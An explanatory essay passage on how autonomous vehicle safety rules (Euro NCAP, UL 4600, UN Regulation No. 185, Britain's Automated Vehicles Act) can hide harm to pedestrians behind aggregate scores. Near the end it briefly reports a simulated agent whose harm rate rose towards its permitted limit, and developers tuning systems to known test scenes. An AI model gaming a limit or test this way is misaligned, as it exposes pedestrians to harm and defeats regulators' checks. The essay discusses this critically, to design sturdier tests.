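How well a minimum score for each area protects pedestrians depends on how the areas are defined. In 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its rating around the stages of a crash, such as avoiding the crash and protecting people during it. Pedestrians and car occupants now share those stages, so good occupant results could hide poor pedestrian results within a stage, just as a shared limit on all collisions during training could hide pedestrian collisions. Pedestrians would therefore need their own minimum within the stage.

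*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb et al., 2020) describes release decisions that also use several kinds of evidence, including analysis of possible hazards, staged tests of collision avoidance, large amounts of simulated driving and tests on public roads. Senior staff review the results together instead of combining them with a formula. Experienced reviewers can notice a problem that a formula doesn't cover, but they can also excuse a bad pedestrian result because everything else looks good. Preventing this requires a rule, written down before the results arrive, that the system must pass each test separately.

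#### Safety performance indicators

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, developers should attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in that argument. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that a claim is false or in doubt.

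If a developer claims that its cars stay stopped for school buses, for example, the indicator could be how often they pass illegally per encounter. If that rate crossed the threshold, the developer would have to correct the car or the claim, even if nobody had been hurt. For pedestrians, indicators could include failures to yield at crossings, close passes, and the share of pedestrians the car detects too late to brake gently.

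Indicators of this kind give a warning before anybody is hurt, if they track danger. In October 2026, the European Commission presented UN regulators with a test of two of them on American recordings of ordinary driving that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.883, and time to collision reached 0.832. The first figure means that the distance indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time.

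That is good but not enough for an alarm on its own. Crashes are so rare that an indicator which wrongly flags even 1% of normal driving will produce far more false alarms than true ones. The better of the two indicators measures the gap to another vehicle, which has no bearing on a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A set of indicators needs some that are specifically about pedestrians, or it will hide harm to them just as the total does.

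### What the law requires

#### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

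The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation is adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected entry into force sooner, in about a month. The other text has no direct force in national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, or explains in writing why it can't. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its regulations.

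The rules require automated driving to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver and free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes two further requirements from the draft global text. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. Manufacturers must submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system, and monitor and report what their vehicles do after release.

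Sidley adds that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements. It therefore has no numerical limit on pedestrian deaths or injuries. The requirement not to cause a collision covers pedestrians along with everyone else, but it may do little to protect a pedestrian who steps out by mistake, since the car arguably did not cause that collision. The closest the draft seems to come to treating pedestrians separately is an annex that lists pedestrian and cyclist behaviours, presumably for use in describing traffic situations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reproduces a session report in which experts noted that the annex lists animal behaviours just as specifically. The list is useful for planning tests, but it isn't itself a requirement that a system can pass or fail.

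Comparing the system with a careful driver instead of an average one raises the standard, but a system that meets it can still shift risk from one group to another. Suppose careful drivers kill half as many people as average drivers in the earlier example, or 6 per billion miles, including 1 pedestrian. The automated system also kills 6 people per billion miles, but three times as many of them are pedestrians.

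Whether that counts as equivalent safety depends on how the manufacturer makes the comparison. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed revision to the official guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept. Under this revision, manufacturers explain how they apply the concept, may combine several approaches, and need not favour any one of them. A manufacturer could model how a careful driver would respond to each situation, including those with pedestrians, or define the behaviour it expects from such a driver. Either approach could protect pedestrians well if an authority insists on seeing the results for pedestrians separately.

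Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparing a system with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also warned against letting broad findings of "overall safety" replace enforceable standards, which applies the complaint about total scores to the law. It asked for independent checks so that a safety case isn't assessed only by its author. In a 2024 survey for the organisation, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" showing that automated vehicles can detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver.

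The argument for flexible rules is that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and easy to prepare for. Vehicles, cities and software differ too much for one number to suit them all. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafters relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. But flexible rules still need a way to check compliance, and that part is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a British paper in September listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a specific provision for assessment. A guidance document went to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026.

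#### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which the authorities use when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without these vehicles.

The second aim is a statutory form of positive risk balance. The example system would meet it because it halves total deaths. The system might fail the first aim if ministers apply the comparison to pedestrians separately. But neither aim mentions vulnerable road users, so the Act doesn't guarantee them a separate test. Ministers could add one to the principles without changing the Act.

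### The cost of many tests

Each extra test is another chance for a safe system to fail by bad luck. Suppose a developer runs 12 tests, each for a different kind of incident, and a safe system averages 5 incidents in each test. Incidents occur at random, so the count is sometimes higher. A second system is equally safe in 11 of the tests but averages 10 incidents in the pedestrian test.

| Rule for each test | Safe system fails at least one of the 12 | Dangerous system passes the pedestrian test |
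|---|---|---|
| Fail at 10 or more incidents | 32% | 46% |
| Fail at 13 or more | 2% | 79% |
| Drive four times as far, fail at 35 or more | 2% | 19% |

Under the first rule, nearly a third of safe systems would fail at least one test. Relaxing the rule solves that, but then the dangerous system usually passes the test meant to catch it. Only more driving improves both figures, and that takes money and time, during which human drivers continue to cause deaths. This is a good reason to keep the list of decisive tests short and to use the other measurements as warnings that lead to an investigation.

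Retesting can make a strict rule ineffective. If the developer of the dangerous system may repeat the first pedestrian test after failing it, the system has an 84% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The regulator should therefore count all attempts together unless the developer has changed the system, and even then the old results are some evidence about the new version.

A threshold can also become a target. A developer who needs fewer than 10 incidents gains nothing on that test by going from 8 to 2, and has some reason to work instead on another test that the system is failing. When a simulated agent was trained with limits on harm, its rate of harm rose towards the permitted maximum. Developers can also tune a system to known test scenes, for example by making it brake perfectly for a dummy that always steps out from the left.

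Regulators can make this harder by keeping some test scenes secret, changing them regularly and comparing the results with injuries on real roads. They can also tighten the limits as systems improve. These steps are more complicated than reading one number, and small companies will find them harder to afford than large ones.
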